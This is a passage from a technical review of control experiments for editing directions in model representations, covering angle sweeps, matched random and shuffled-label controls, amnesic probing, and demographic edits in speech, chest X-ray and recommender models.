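| Share of pairs judged neutral | 0.394 | 0.519 | 0.405 |
| Share with a probability of "neutral" above 0.7 | 0.114 | 0.297 | 0.118 |

Removing the gender direction helped on every measure, while removing a random one did little. This is decent evidence that the improvement didn't come from deleting a dimension or from retraining. But a typical random direction in 300 dimensions has a cosine of only 0.06 with the gender direction, so the test can't show how precisely "he" minus "she" captures gender. Dev and colleagues also had gender directions computed from men's and women's names and from a longer list of gendered words. These had cosines of 0.80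 and 0.76 with "he" minus "she", or angles of about 37 and 41 degrees. Removing them as further controls would have made a much harder comparison. The results for the eight random directions are also reported only as an average, so readers can't tell whether any single one did well.

The average effect of the controls is even less informative when the edit is a shift. Under the linear formula, the effects of random shifts average to zero even if each is sizeable, because the positive and negative effects cancel. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), the learned directions had an average effect of 0.124 on the paper's scale, while the controls averaged close to zero. It is more useful to compare the learned directions' effect with the spread of the controls' effects. The paper does this too, but with only 20 controls of each kind per setting. It reasonably concludes that the effect is specific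 to the learned direction, but that other directions may also represent the behaviour.

### What sweeps over angles have found

Experiments at intermediate angles are very rare, and there seems to be no published sweep for sex, race or any other protected attribute. The closest is Luo and colleagues' work on sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong.

One study steered Qwen3-14B along a mean-difference direction and measured how far this moved the model's preference towards the correct answer on 128 questions. It compared this direction with 960 controls: 320 random directions, 320 random combinations of the eight directions in which the representations vary most, and 320 directions built from the original data with scrambled labels. Afterwards, it calculated each control's cosine with the mean-difference direction and grouped the results by cosine.

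| Average cosine with the real direction | Angle | Effect predicted by the cosine rule | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0° | 100% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 26° | 90% | 97% |
| 0.69 | 46° | 69% | 91% |
| 0.49 | 61° | 49% | 85% |
| 0.30 | 73° | 30% | 73% |
| 0.00 | 90° | 0% | 29% |
| −0.49 | 119° | −49% | −17% |
| −0.88 | 152° | −88% | −80% |

The effect rose steadily with the cosine between the tested direction and the real one, and reversing the real direction gave −92% of its effect. But near the real direction, the effect fell much more slowly than the cosine. A direction 61 degrees away still had 85% of the effect, so the experiment barely distinguishes the real direction from those whose cosine with it is only about 0.5. The real direction still had a much larger effect than any of the 320 random directions, and most papers check only that comparison.

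The set-up explains some of the flatness. Luo and colleagues scaled each step until it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by a fixed amount, so steps could be longer in directions that hardly affect the output. The steps were also too large for the linear approximation to hold, since random directions averaged more than a quarter of the full effect instead of zero. The rows also differ in more than their angle, because the controls near 90 degrees were mostly random while those at small angles mostly came from scrambled labels. These results cover one behaviour at one layer of one model.

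The small angles were unintentional. Each item in the data was a pair of texts, one of each kind. To remove the link with sycophancy, the team scrambled the labels by randomly flipping the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. But if the differences all lie roughly along one line, the average still lies near that line after flipping, and rescaling it to full length restores much of the original direction or its opposite. A quarter of these controls had a cosine above 0.5 with the real direction, and the four that outperformed it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. Collecting more pairs doesn't solve the problem, so anyone who makes controls by scrambling labels should publish the controls' angles to the real direction.

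Luo and colleagues also ran a small experiment with the construction from the start of this section, but measured angles from the gradient g instead of from a learned direction. They built controls with cosines from 0.02 to 0.20 (angles from 89 to 78 degrees), using four choices of v at each cosine. Increasing the cosine tenfold raised the effect only 2.5 times, from 1.70 to 4.27. The real steering direction was 81 degrees from the gradient and had an effect of 4.23.

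Sadeghi and Becker effectively tested intermediate angles too, because their family of directions turns gradually from the probe's direction to the mean difference. Across the 14 directions, the curves predicted by their cosine calculation correlated with the measured curves at 0.91 to 1.00. The predicted effect sizes were less consistently accurate. For truthfulness in Llama, a direction predicted to have 74% of the mean difference's effect had 74%, but in Gemma, a direction predicted to have 53% had 107%.

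Sadeghi and Becker's steps disturbed the model far less than those of Luo and colleagues, which may be why the linear rule did better. But they tested only one direction at each angle, so they could not average over v. If the part of a direction perpendicular to the mean difference also influences the behaviour, its effect does not average out, and they attribute some of the misses to this.

Several other papers vary an angle without testing controls in this way. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, use the same two-vector formula to rotate the representation until it makes a chosen angle with a fixed concept direction. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates representations within a plane and tests whether the choice of plane matters. Steering got noticeably worse in most models when the plane contained the concept direction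 and a random one, and five of the six models hardly responded when both directions were random. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, tried this kind of rotation as a baseline in three models and found no consistent relation between the angle and the behaviour.

A proper sweep of angles could also settle a theoretical disagreement. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) assumes that successful steering needs movement both along an example's own concept axis and away from it. It models the effect as a power of cos θ multiplied by a power of sin θ, where θ is the angle from that axis. If both powers are positive, steering exactly along the axis would have no effect. If they are also equal, the best direction would be 45 degrees from the axis. Under the linear rule,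 the average effect peaks at zero degrees, so measurements at 0, 30 and 60 degrees could easily distinguish the two models.

### The angle depends on the units

The angle between two directions, such as 30 degrees, depends partly on how the coordinates are scaled. The steps (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. If the second feature is measured in units a tenth of the size, the same steps become (1, 10) and (1, −10), which are 169 degrees apart. A model's designer could make this change without altering any output, by multiplying one number in the representation by ten and dividing the next linear layer's weights on it by ten.

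A 90-degree control that leaves the probe's score unchanged will do so in any units. The weight vector (1, 1) gives the step (1, −1) a score of zero. In the new units the weights are (1, 0.1) and the step is (1, −10), so the score is still zero. The controls at 30 and 60 degrees may not keep their angles to the weight vector when the units change. The probe direction also changes, because the new weights point along (1, 0.1) while the old shift has become (1, 10).

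The units also affect the distribution of random directions. In raw coordinates, a random shift moves every feature by a similar amount on average, which may be a large change for a feature that hardly varies and a small one for a feature that varies a lot. In standardised coordinates, it moves each feature by a similar fraction of its standard deviation on average.

One solution is to replace the dot product a · b with aᵀMb, where M is a matrix chosen for a reason. Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a version of this for language models in 2024, the "causal inner product", under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. Sadeghi and Becker note that this inner product relates the directions used for probing to those used for steering.

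Setting M = Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the within-group covariance, gives a simple example of such a product. When the units change, M changes with them so that every angle stays the same. Multiplying the mean difference δ by M also gives the ideal probe's weights, Σ⁻¹δ. In the two-feature example, the angle between the probe direction and the mean difference is 39 degrees with the ordinary dot product and 16 degrees with this one. A control described as "30 degrees from the probe direction" is therefore closer to the probe direction than the mean difference is if the researcher used the ordinary dot product, but further away if they used this one.

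## What must be matched between the probe direction and its controls

The angle between a control direction and the probe direction determines how much they have in common. The two edits can still differ in other ways, and some of those differences could make the probe direction look specific when it isn't. For instance, if the control shift is shorter, its smaller effect may come from its length rather than its direction.

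| Alternative explanation | What to hold equal | How |
|---|---|---|
| A longer step changes the model more | Length of the shift | Rescale the control |
| The step takes the representation further outside its usual range | Variance of the data along the direction | Use control directions with similar variance |
| Deleting more dimensions loses more information | Number of directions removed | Delete equally many control directions |
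| The edit disturbs everything the model does | Disruption of unrelated outputs | Adjust each control's strength until its disruption is the same |
| The fitting procedure finds influential directions whatever the labels are | Fitting procedure | Refit on shuffled labels |
| The researcher reported the best of many settings | Search over layers and strengths | Give the controls the same search, or measure on held-out data |

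A single control usually can't match all of these, because two shifts of equal length generally cause different amounts of disruption. Careful studies therefore use several kinds of control.

### Length, variance and disruption

Length is the easiest property to match, and a random vector of the right length can have a surprisingly large effect. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, 2026) studied questions about who currently holds a position, such as head of state. They picked cases where a language model favoured a former holder but named the newer one when the question included a date. They computed the average change that the date made to the representation, added it to the representation of the undated question, and counted how often the model switched to the newer answer.

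| Model | Switched with the real direction | Switched with a random vector of equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 52% | 26% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 62% | 18% |
| Mistral-7B | 29% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 31% |

The random vector does well partly because every case starts with the outdated answer, so any disturbance that changes the preference counts as a success. The same would happen in a fairness experiment that edited only the applicants a model had wrongly rejected. The real direction clearly beats the random one in the two Qwen models, but in Mistral it adds only five percentage points, and without the control the whole 29% would have seemed to come from the direction.

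In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, the random control lowered the share of social events in the stories, so the apparent size of the probe direction's effect depends on the baseline. Compared with unedited stories, steering at the weaker of the two strengths raised the share by 17.1 percentage points or lowered it by 24.4, so pushing down seems to work better. Compared with the random control, it raised the share by 23.7 points or lowered it by 17.8, which suggests the opposite. If disturbing the model itself lowers the share, the comparison with the random control gives the better estimate, though it rests on a single random direction.

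Shifts of equal length can also differ in how unusual they are for the data. In the two-feature example, the variance within each group is 0.22 along the probe direction and 1.78 along the perpendicular one. A shift of length 1 is 2.1 standard deviations along the probe direction but only 0.75 along the perpendicular, so the control shift is much closer to ordinary variation. The narrative study set its shift strengths in standard deviations along the probe direction, but gave the random control the same length regardless of how spread out the data were along the control direction.

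Variance matters even more for projection, because the edit moves each representation by its own component along the direction. In the example, deleting the perpendicular direction removes eight times as much within-group variance as deleting the probe direction. An unmatched control can therefore be a much larger or smaller edit than the one it is supposed to check.

Drawing controls from high-variance directions can make them much harder for the real direction to beat. In Luo and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, the real direction had an effect of 4.23. The top 5% of ordinary random directions had effects above 2.35, while the top 5% of random combinations of the eight highest-variance directions had effects above 3.84.

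To match disruption, researchers compare the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts before and after the edit. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. For a small shift of length α along a unit direction c, it is approximately

κ = ½ α² cᵀFc,

where the matrix F, called the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to movement in each direction. Doubling the length quadruples the disruption. Solving for α and multiplying by g · c, the rate at which the behaviour changes along c, gives the effect at a fixed amount of disruption:

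√(2κ) × (g · c)/√(cᵀFc).

This control compares how much each direction changes the behaviour for a given amount of unwanted disruption. If a random direction causes a quarter of the probe direction's disruption for a shift of the same length, the control uses a shift twice as long along the random direction.

Researchers find the right length for each control edit by trial and error, using only the unrelated prompts. If they also looked at the behaviour under test, they could end up tuning the controls to fail. The match holds only for the prompts they used, so two edits that disturb ordinary text equally may disturb arithmetic or medical text differently.

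### Refitting on shuffled labels

A random vector doesn't reflect the biases of the procedure used to fit the probe. If the labels "man" and "woman" are assigned to people at random, the difference between the two groups' means is sampling noise, but it leans towards high-variance directions because the noise is larger there. A probe with little penalty multiplies the same noise by the inverse covariance, Σ⁻¹, and so leans towards low-variance directions instead. If the model is sensitive to the directions a fitting method favours, a vector fitted to random labels by that method will change the model's behaviour more than a random vector would.

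The control is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure with the same examples, layer and penalty. This also roughly matches the variance of the representations along the real and control directions, because the fitting procedure tends to influence that variance in the same way for both.

Shuffled directions can still overlap with the real one, as they did in Luo and colleagues' experiment. The team found a simple way to predict how much. Let dᵢ be the difference within pair i, and u the unit vector along the average difference. The typical cosine between a shuffled direction and the real one is approximately

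A = √(average of (dᵢ · u)²) / √(average of |dᵢ|²).

Adding more pairs shrinks the shuffled vector and its component along u at the same rate, so their ratio stays the same. In the main experiment, A was 0.61 and the measured value was 0.58. Across 21 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the measured value ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, so substantial overlap was normal for this type of data.

Data about sex or race usually consist of separate people, not matched pairs. For these data, a similar calculation shows that the typical cosine between a shuffled mean difference and the real direction is the square root of the share of the data's total variance along the real direction. If that share is 1%, the cosine is about 0.1. Overlap, which can be checked with one line of code, should therefore be a smaller problem here unless the attribute accounts for much of the variation in the data.

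### The search over layers and strengths

Researchers often try an edit at many layers and strengths and report the setting that worked best. Ten layers and ten strengths give 100 settings. If none had a real effect and their errors were independent, the best would still appear about 2.5 standard errors above zero. Neighbouring settings give similar results, so the real inflation is smaller, but it favours the probe direction whenever the controls are tested at only one setting.

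Choosing the setting on one set of examples and measuring its effect on another keeps a lucky choice from inflating the result. Hossain and colleagues compared their direction with a rival built from the same model's representations. At first they built both directions from the whole benchmark and picked the strengths that scored best on the cases they reported. Their direction led by 14 and 15 percentage points in the two Qwen models. When they built the directions and chose the strengths on separate data, the lead shrank to six points in one model and zero in the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. These tests used only 32 and 39 cases, so they could have missed a modest real advantage.

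Even with held-out data, the comparison isn't completely fair, because the chosen layer suits the probe direction. A control might have its largest effect three layers later. Fixing this requires a separate search for each control, which multiplies the compute needed for the experiment by the number of settings.

Choosing which model to study is also a form of search. The narrative study first piloted its steering on two models, with 30 stories per condition. In OLMo, the two opposite shifts changed the stories in opposite directions, as intended. In Gemma, at the strength where clear effects first appeared, both shifts lowered the share of social events, and most of the stories degenerated (22 of 30 under one shift and 29 of 30 under the other). The main experiment used only OLMo. Its 100 random seeds included the 30 from the pilot, so it wasn't an entirely fresh test.

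### Three controls in one experiment

*How Far Can You Steer?* (November 2026) combined most of these ideas. It steered four language models along mean-difference directions for seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal. Each test question had two possible answers, only one of which showed the behaviour. The study used validation questions to choose a layer, then chose the strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three standard benchmarks within a set limit. This produced 109 distinct combinations of model, behaviour, layer and strength.

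Steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points on new questions. The increase on the validation questions was 12.5 points, so the search had hardly inflated the validation figure.

At each of the 109 settings, the study then tested 20 random vectors of the same length, 20 directions refitted on shuffled labels, and 20 random vectors adjusted to cause the same disruption. For the last group, it measured disruption as the KL divergence on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours, and accepted a control if its disruption was within 10% of the real direction's. The adjustment met this criterion in 94.7% of attempts.

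| Control | Average gain | Settings where the real direction beat the 97.5th percentile of the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Same length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 72% |
| Same disruption | 0.003 | 84% |

The last column is more informative than the average, where the positive and negative effects of random shifts cancel. By that measure, the shuffled labels were the hardest control to beat, particularly in Llama 3.1, where the real direction beat them at only 53% of settings. The likely reason is the overlap that Luo and colleagues described, since this study also swapped labels within pairs. A shuffled direction that resembles the real one has a similar effect, and one that resembles its opposite has the reverse effect, so the effects vary widely but average near zero.

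With only 20 controls, the 97.5th percentile falls between the two largest values under the usual interpolation. A direction no better than its controls would therefore exceed it 5 to 10% of the time, not 2.5%, so the study treats these percentages as descriptive. Even so, 72% is far more than chance would produce, although the 109 results aren't independent because many share a model, a behaviour and a direction.

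### The rank test

The p-value formula in the previous section comes from ranking the probe direction among its N controls. If the probe direction were another draw from the same family as the controls, each of the N + 1 directions would be equally likely to have the largest effect, so the probe direction would rank first with probability 1/(N + 1).

The p-value reaches its minimum once the probe direction has a larger effect than every control, and even an effect a hundred times larger can't lower it further. With 20 controls, the minimum is 0.048, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99 controls.

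Luo and colleagues corrected for their three families of 320 controls with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest of three p-values by three and the largest by one. No random direction did as well as the real one, which gives 3 × 1/321 = 0.009 and passes their threshold of 0.01. Four of the shuffled directions did better than the real one, which gives 5/321 = 0.016 and fails. The result therefore depended on the four strongly overlapping vectors described earlier.

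The narrative study had the same limit in a different analysis, which compared its probes with predictions made from the text alone. It ran 1,300 tests with 10,000 random resamples each, so the smallest possible p-value was about 0.0001. After correction, the first test needed a p-value below 0.00004, which would have required about 26,000 resamples per test. No result could have been significant, however strong, so the paper doesn't treat the lack of significance as evidence of no difference.

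A low p-value means that the direction is unusual for the family of controls it was compared with. The same direction can easily be unusual among random vectors but ordinary among shuffled ones. The p-value also doesn't measure how much larger the direction's effect is than the controls' effects.

### Amnesic probing: remove, compare, restore

For projections, the best-known control is the one that Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced to find out which grammatical properties the language model BERT uses to predict words. Their method has three steps:

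1. Remove the property from the model's representations with INLP, and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting words.
2. Remove the same number of random directions instead. If this does as much damage or more, there is no evidence that the model uses the property.
3. Restore the property by attaching a short vector that encodes its true value for each word, and retrain the later layers. If accuracy returns, the loss of the property was enough to explain the damage.

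In the main test, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy started at about 94%. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59% for guessing. Removing this property left word prediction accuracy at 94.2%, slightly higher than before, so this part of the model didn't need it. Removing the 12 basic parts of speech lowered accuracy to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%.

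The comparison is less clear when INLP removes a very large number of directions. INLP took 738 directions out of a 768-dimensional representation to remove information about 41 syntactic dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions also lowered it to 12.3%, which left little difference for the comparison to measure.

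Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and added the two methods that remove far fewer directions. For the main test, they report these accuracies, from a starting point of 94.12%:

| Property and method | Directions removed | After removing the property | After equal random removal |
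|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency, INLP | 779 | 8.74 | 4.67 |
| Syntactic dependency, mean projection | 41 | 79.49 | 93.98 |
| Fine parts of speech, INLP | 765 | 14.60 | 4.86 |
| Fine parts of speech, mean projection | 45 | 65.39 | 93.85 |
| Basic parts of speech, INLP | 240 | 72.95 | 90.21 |
| Basic parts of speech, mean projection | 12 | 86.87 | 94.05 |

The first row shows the largest drop in accuracy, but it is no evidence that BERT uses syntactic dependencies, because removing random directions lowered accuracy even more. That is almost certainly because a representation of 768 numbers has only 768 independent directions, so removing 779 random ones leaves nothing, and 4.67% is what BERT scores when every word has the same empty representation. The INLP directions evidently overlapped enough to leave a little of the representation intact.

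In the second row, removing the random directions lowered accuracy by 0.14 percentage points, while removing the dependency directions lowered it by 14.6. The loss of 41 dimensions can't by itself explain the larger drop. That drop is much smaller than with INLP, but nearly all of it is linked to directions that separate the dependency labels. The LEACE results support the same conclusion, with 86.82% against 93.71%.

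A conclusion about what BERT uses shouldn't depend on how many directions the researcher removes. INLP narrowly passed this test for dependencies in the original study, which removed 738 directions, but failed it in the repeat, which removed 779.

The smaller edits also did better in the restoration step. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the dependency labels back, accuracy rose to 96.75% after mean projection and 87.06% after INLP. The result for mean projection is above the original 94.12% because the model gets extra information and extra training. Elazar and colleagues found that the same step adds three or four points to an unedited model's accuracy, so full recovery would be 97 or 98%.

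The 87.06% is harder to interpret. There are 41 dependency labels and tens of thousands of words, so the labels alone could never identify the right word that often. The retrained layers must have learned to use the little information about the words that INLP had left, which the original layers couldn't use. Part of the recovery therefore comes from retraining rather than from the restored property, so a fair comparison would also retrain the layers after random removal.

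For sex, mean projection and LEACE each remove one direction, so the matching control removes one random direction. That control is easy to beat, for the reasons given in the previous section. Matching the number of directions prevents the failure in the first row of the table, but it doesn't make the test hard to pass.

### The cost of the group and the cost of extra directions

*Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri, 2026) uses a more demanding set of controls on models that forecast students' progress. Such a model tracks a few measurements, such as a student's recent share of correct answers, and predicts the next step. The paper's edit deletes four directions: one that separates two groups of students, and three more that are closely tied to it in the model's forecasts. The edited model forecasts much less accurately, which could be because it lost information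 about the group or just because it lost four directions.

They compared the edit with others that also delete four directions, and with LEACE, which deletes only the group's direction. On data from the ASSISTments tutoring system, the average errors were:

| Edit | Forecast error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.007 |
| Four random directions | 0.024 |
| Four directions, labels shuffled between students | 0.037 |
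| Four directions, labels shuffled between schools | 0.045 |
| Four directions, real labels | 0.058 |
| Group direction only (LEACE) | 0.055 |

Deleting the four directions with the least variance barely changed the error, so losing four directions isn't harmful in itself. Deleting directions fitted to shuffled labels did more damage than deleting random ones, so the procedure picks influential directions even when the labels are meaningless. The groups were schools with better and worse results, so all students at a school had the same label. Shuffling labels between schools kept that pattern and was a tougher control than shuffling them between students, which broke it. The same applies to race if patients of different races tend to go to different hospitals.

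LEACE alone accounts for 94% of the increase in error, so the group direction causes nearly all the damage on these data. The result was the opposite for gender in a dataset of distance-learning students. The error was 0.0030 with no edit, 0.0053 with LEACE and 0.0242 with all four directions. Only 11% of the increase came from the gender direction, and the rest came from the three extra directions. Someone who ran only the four-direction edit might have concluded that the forecasts depended heavily on gender.

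Hounzinhin and colleagues also explain why some groups cost more to remove than others. For the best linear forecast, the smallest possible increase in squared error from making the two groups' average forecasts equal is

variance of the forecast × ρ²,

where ρ is the correlation between the forecast and the best linear prediction of the person's group. For gender, ρ was 0.27 in absolute value, and for disability, in the same dataset, it was 0.77. Squaring these gives 0.07 and 0.59, so removing disability costs about eight times as much, even though the model could hardly tell which students were disabled. The cost depends on whether the group signal lines up with what the model is predicting, and a group can be hard to identify and still expensive to remove.

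The last control, deleting the four directions with the most variance, did almost as much damage as the group edit. It also brought the predicted gap between the groups to zero, without using any group labels. In the ASSISTments data, the fitted group score had a correlation of 0.86 with the students' measured knowledge, so the group direction was largely a knowledge direction, and knowledge also varied most between students. The group edit had beaten random directions and usually the shuffled ones, but those controls couldn't separate group membership from the knowledge correlated with it.

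## What happened when demographic directions were edited in working models

Most teams that have edited demographic directions ran fewer controls than the student-forecasting study, and several ran none. Their results range from large improvements to clear harm, partly because they used different models, measured different fairness gaps, and moved the representations to different places.

### Speech recognition

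Bourrel and colleagues edited three speech recognisers: Whisper-medium, HuBERT-large and Wav2Vec2-large. They used volunteer recordings from Common Voice and recordings from the Speech Accent Archive, in which everyone reads the same English passage. On Common Voice, a linear probe at each recogniser's best layer predicted sex with a macro-F1 of 0.924 to 0.941. Macro-F1 measures accuracy with every group weighted equally, and guessing would score 0.5. Accent was harder to predict (0.544 to 0.696, with 0.19 for guessing), and so was age (0.354 to 0.397, with 0.20 for guessing).

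The team computed directions in two ways, from the mean difference and from a probe's weights, and shifted only recordings from the group with the higher error rate. They tried many combinations of model, groups, layer and strength, then reran 22 of them, including the most promising. The share of words the recogniser got wrong fell in 18 reruns, and in nine of these the 95% interval lay entirely below zero. The largest fall was 0.68 percentage points. They followed four of the reruns through the later layers:

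| Recogniser and shift | Direction | Recordings the next layer's probe assigns to the target group | Word error rate before | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, men towards women | Probe | 5.5% → 99.9% | 12.8% | −0.24 |
| HuBERT, teens towards forties | Mean difference | 17.9% → 98.5% | 27.6% | −0.44 |
| HuBERT, Spanish towards English speakers | Mean difference | 2.8% → 47.2% | 12.0% | −0.68 |
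| Wav2Vec2, men towards women | Probe | 8.1% → 99.9% | 36.8% | +0.12 |

The edit for Spanish speakers lowered errors most, although it moved the probe least. It closed only 8% of the error gap with English speakers, and this result comes from 36 recordings. The edit for teenagers closed 4% of their gap with people in their forties.

The Whisper result looks better on this scale. The gap between men and women was only 0.76 points, so an improvement of 0.24 points closed 31% of it. The direction came from the Speech Accent Archive and was tested on Common Voice, so it can't have been fitted to quirks of the test recordings.

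In Wav2Vec2, the edit made the probe classify more recordings as women's, but the recogniser made more errors. The rise in errors could be noise, since errors fell in about 14% of the bootstrap resamples. The more informative result is that the shift had almost disappeared by the final layer, where a probe assigned 40.6% of the edited recordings to women, compared with 39.7% of the unedited ones. In Whisper, the shift survived to the encoder's final layer (96.5% compared with 5.1%), but the recogniser improved only slightly. So the shift has to last to affect the output, but it may have little effect even then.

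The layer where a probe predicts an attribute best may be a poor place to edit it. In Whisper, probes predicted sex best at layer 9, but the mean-difference edit worked best at layer 23, and the correlation between the two rankings of layers was almost exactly zero. For age in HuBERT, probing worked best at layer 13 and editing at layer 12, with a correlation of 0.64.

Bourrel and colleagues ran no systematic control directions, and they list the ones a follow-up should include:

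- random directions of equal length;
- mean differences computed from shuffled labels;
- the opposite direction;
- the difference between two halves of the same group.

The last of these keeps the procedure for computing the direction but removes the demographic contrast. They would also apply each edit to the other groups to look for side effects.

Without such controls, the nine improvements can't be credited to the demographic directions. The intervals are also too optimistic, because the team chose many of these settings after they had already done well. If the 22 edits did nothing and nobody had selected them, about one interval in 40 would fall entirely below zero by chance. Nine out of 22 is far above that rate, but the rate doesn't account for the selection.

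### Chest X-rays

Kim and colleagues removed 24 patient attributes, one at a time, from the embeddings of six image models. For an attribute with two values, their method uses each patient's known label to subtract the mean difference between the groups. They then retrained a linear classifier for each of ten findings, such as an enlarged heart, and measured how much its AUROC fell.

| Attribute removed | AUROC of a linear probe for the attribute | Average fall in AUROC for the findings |
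|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.830 | 0.0015 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The other attributes serve as a kind of control. Removing heart failure reduced performance 12 times as much as removing race, so the method can detect an attribute that a linear classifier relies on. This makes the tiny effect of removing sex more informative than it would be alone.

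The loss in performance depended mainly on how strongly the attribute was associated with the findings. Kim and colleagues measured this association with odds ratios, which compare the odds of a finding in patients with and without the attribute, and it accounted for 51% of the variation in the loss. Heart failure, for example, often appears on an X-ray as an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs. Sex is easy to see on an X-ray but is only weakly associated with most of these findings.

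The result applies to linear classifiers. After the edit, a neural network could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. The team also tried nonlinear removal on five attributes, with matched random directions as a control. Removing sex and race again had the smallest effects, about a fifth as large as the effect of removing heart failure.

Removing race information barely narrowed the fairness gap between racial groups. The gap, measured as the difference between the highest and lowest AUROC among four racial groups, went from 0.071 to 0.070, so race information doesn't seem to cause it.

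But this result was almost guaranteed, because a group's AUROC depends only on how the classifier ranks the patients within that group. The edit subtracts the same vector from the representations of all patients of a given race, so a fixed linear classifier still ranks them in the same order, and only the retraining could have changed the gap.

Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation is a fairer test, because it moves patients of the same race by different amounts. Removing them widened the race gap to 0.079. In a similar test, removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together lowered the overall AUROC by 0.026 but left the average sex and age gaps almost unchanged. The gap narrowed in 58 of 120 cases, about as many as expected by chance.

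Askari and Golnari measured a gap that the edit can change more directly: the difference between groups in how often patients with disease are classified as healthy. They used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from the embeddings of two image models, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO, then trained small neural networks on the edited embeddings to classify patients. Each network used the same cut-off for every patient.

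| Measure | BiomedCLIP, before → after | RAD-DINO, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for age (AUROC) | 0.746 → 0.442 | 0.872 → 0.511 |
| Linear probe for race | 0.704 → 0.512 | 0.802 → 0.541 |
| Linear probe for sex | 0.893 → 0.564 | 0.998 → 0.683 |
| Neural-network probe for sex | 0.914 → 0.794 | 0.998 → 0.994 |
| Underdiagnosis gap, under 40 | 0.167 → 0.054 | 0.136 → 0.101 |
| Underdiagnosis gap, 40 to 60 | 0.086 → 0.035 | 0.069 → 0.051 |
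| Underdiagnosis gap, Black patients | 0.095 → 0.044 | 0.106 → 0.096 |

In BiomedCLIP, the edit closed two-thirds of the gap for patients under 40, and the gap narrowed in all three repetitions of the experiment. The fall in the gap for Black patients could be due to chance, since its interval included zero. Before the edit, the classifier missed disease in patients aged 80 and over 2.7 percentage points less often than in the reference group, but afterwards it missed disease in them 3.5 points more often. Overall AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.02.

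These results are consistent with those of Kim and colleagues, because the overall level of a group's scores matters when everyone shares a cut-off. Suppose a classifier has learned that young patients are usually healthy, and therefore gives all of them lower scores for disease. It may still rank them well, but more of those who are ill will fall below the cut-off. Erasing the average difference between age groups removes the easiest way for the classifier to lower a whole group's scores. Kim and colleagues also found larger gaps at a cut-off, where the rate at which healthy patients were flagged differed by 0.14 to 0.17 between age or racial groups.

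Still, Askari and Golnari's experiment doesn't show that the age direction was responsible, because they erased three attributes at once and tested no control directions. Erasing the same number of directions fitted to shuffled labels would show whether the gap shrinks whenever the embedding loses a few influential directions. They also fitted LEACE on all the patients, including the test patients, so the erasure was probably more complete than it would be for new patients.

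### Recommendation systems

An older study shows how much can depend on the way the direction is computed. Beattie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias in Latent Factor Recommendation*, analysed a commercial podcast recommender that represents both users and podcasts as vectors. They trained it once with users' gender as an input and once without. For each version, they computed a gender direction in several ways and compared the results with the mean difference:

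| How the direction was computed | Cosine with the mean difference, gender included | Cosine, gender left out |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, 12,000 random users | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Linear SVM, 5,000 "most biased" users | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Linear SVM, 400 "most biased" users | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| Main axis of differences between random man–woman pairs | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The "most biased" users were those whose vectors aligned best with the mean difference, so the high cosines in the first column are partly a result of how these users were selected. When gender was left out, the direction obtained from the 400 users was 68 degrees from the mean difference.

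The last method failed completely. It was designed for words, where "he" and "she" form a natural pair that differs mainly in gender. A random man and a random woman differ mostly in personal taste, so the axis along which such pairs differ most has little to do with gender.

Beattie and colleagues detected this failure by using random vectors for comparison. They checked whether users aligned with each direction more closely than with a random vector, and more closely than random vectors aligned with that direction. The SVM and mean-difference directions passed every check, but the direction from random pairs failed the second. This is a useful test of whether a direction is related to gender at all, but it doesn't measure what an edit would do.

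The researchers studying the podcast recommender left gender out of its inputs instead of editing any vectors. This lowered an SVM's accuracy at predicting a user's gender from 99% to about 83%. Their conclusion about particular podcasts depended on which direction they used to measure the association with gender. True-crime podcasts became slightly less associated with women when measured along the mean difference (from 0.138 to 0.129), but more associated with women when measured along the direction from the 12,000 random users (from 0.132 to 0.182).

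In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) edited a gender direction in language models that recommend films and books. They gave each model a list of things a user liked and asked for ten recommendations, once with the sentence "The user is a woman" and once with "The user is a man". They computed the mean difference between the two versions and projected it out at the five layers where the versions differed most.

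They measured the effect inside the model by the cosine distance between the two versions' representations, and the effect on behaviour by how much the two ranked lists differed. The score for the lists is zero when they are identical and rises towards one as they share less.

| Model and task | Internal distance, before → after | Difference between lists, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.00324 → 0.00194 | 0.381 → 0.588 |
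| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.00683 → 0.00092 | 0.400 → 0.499 |
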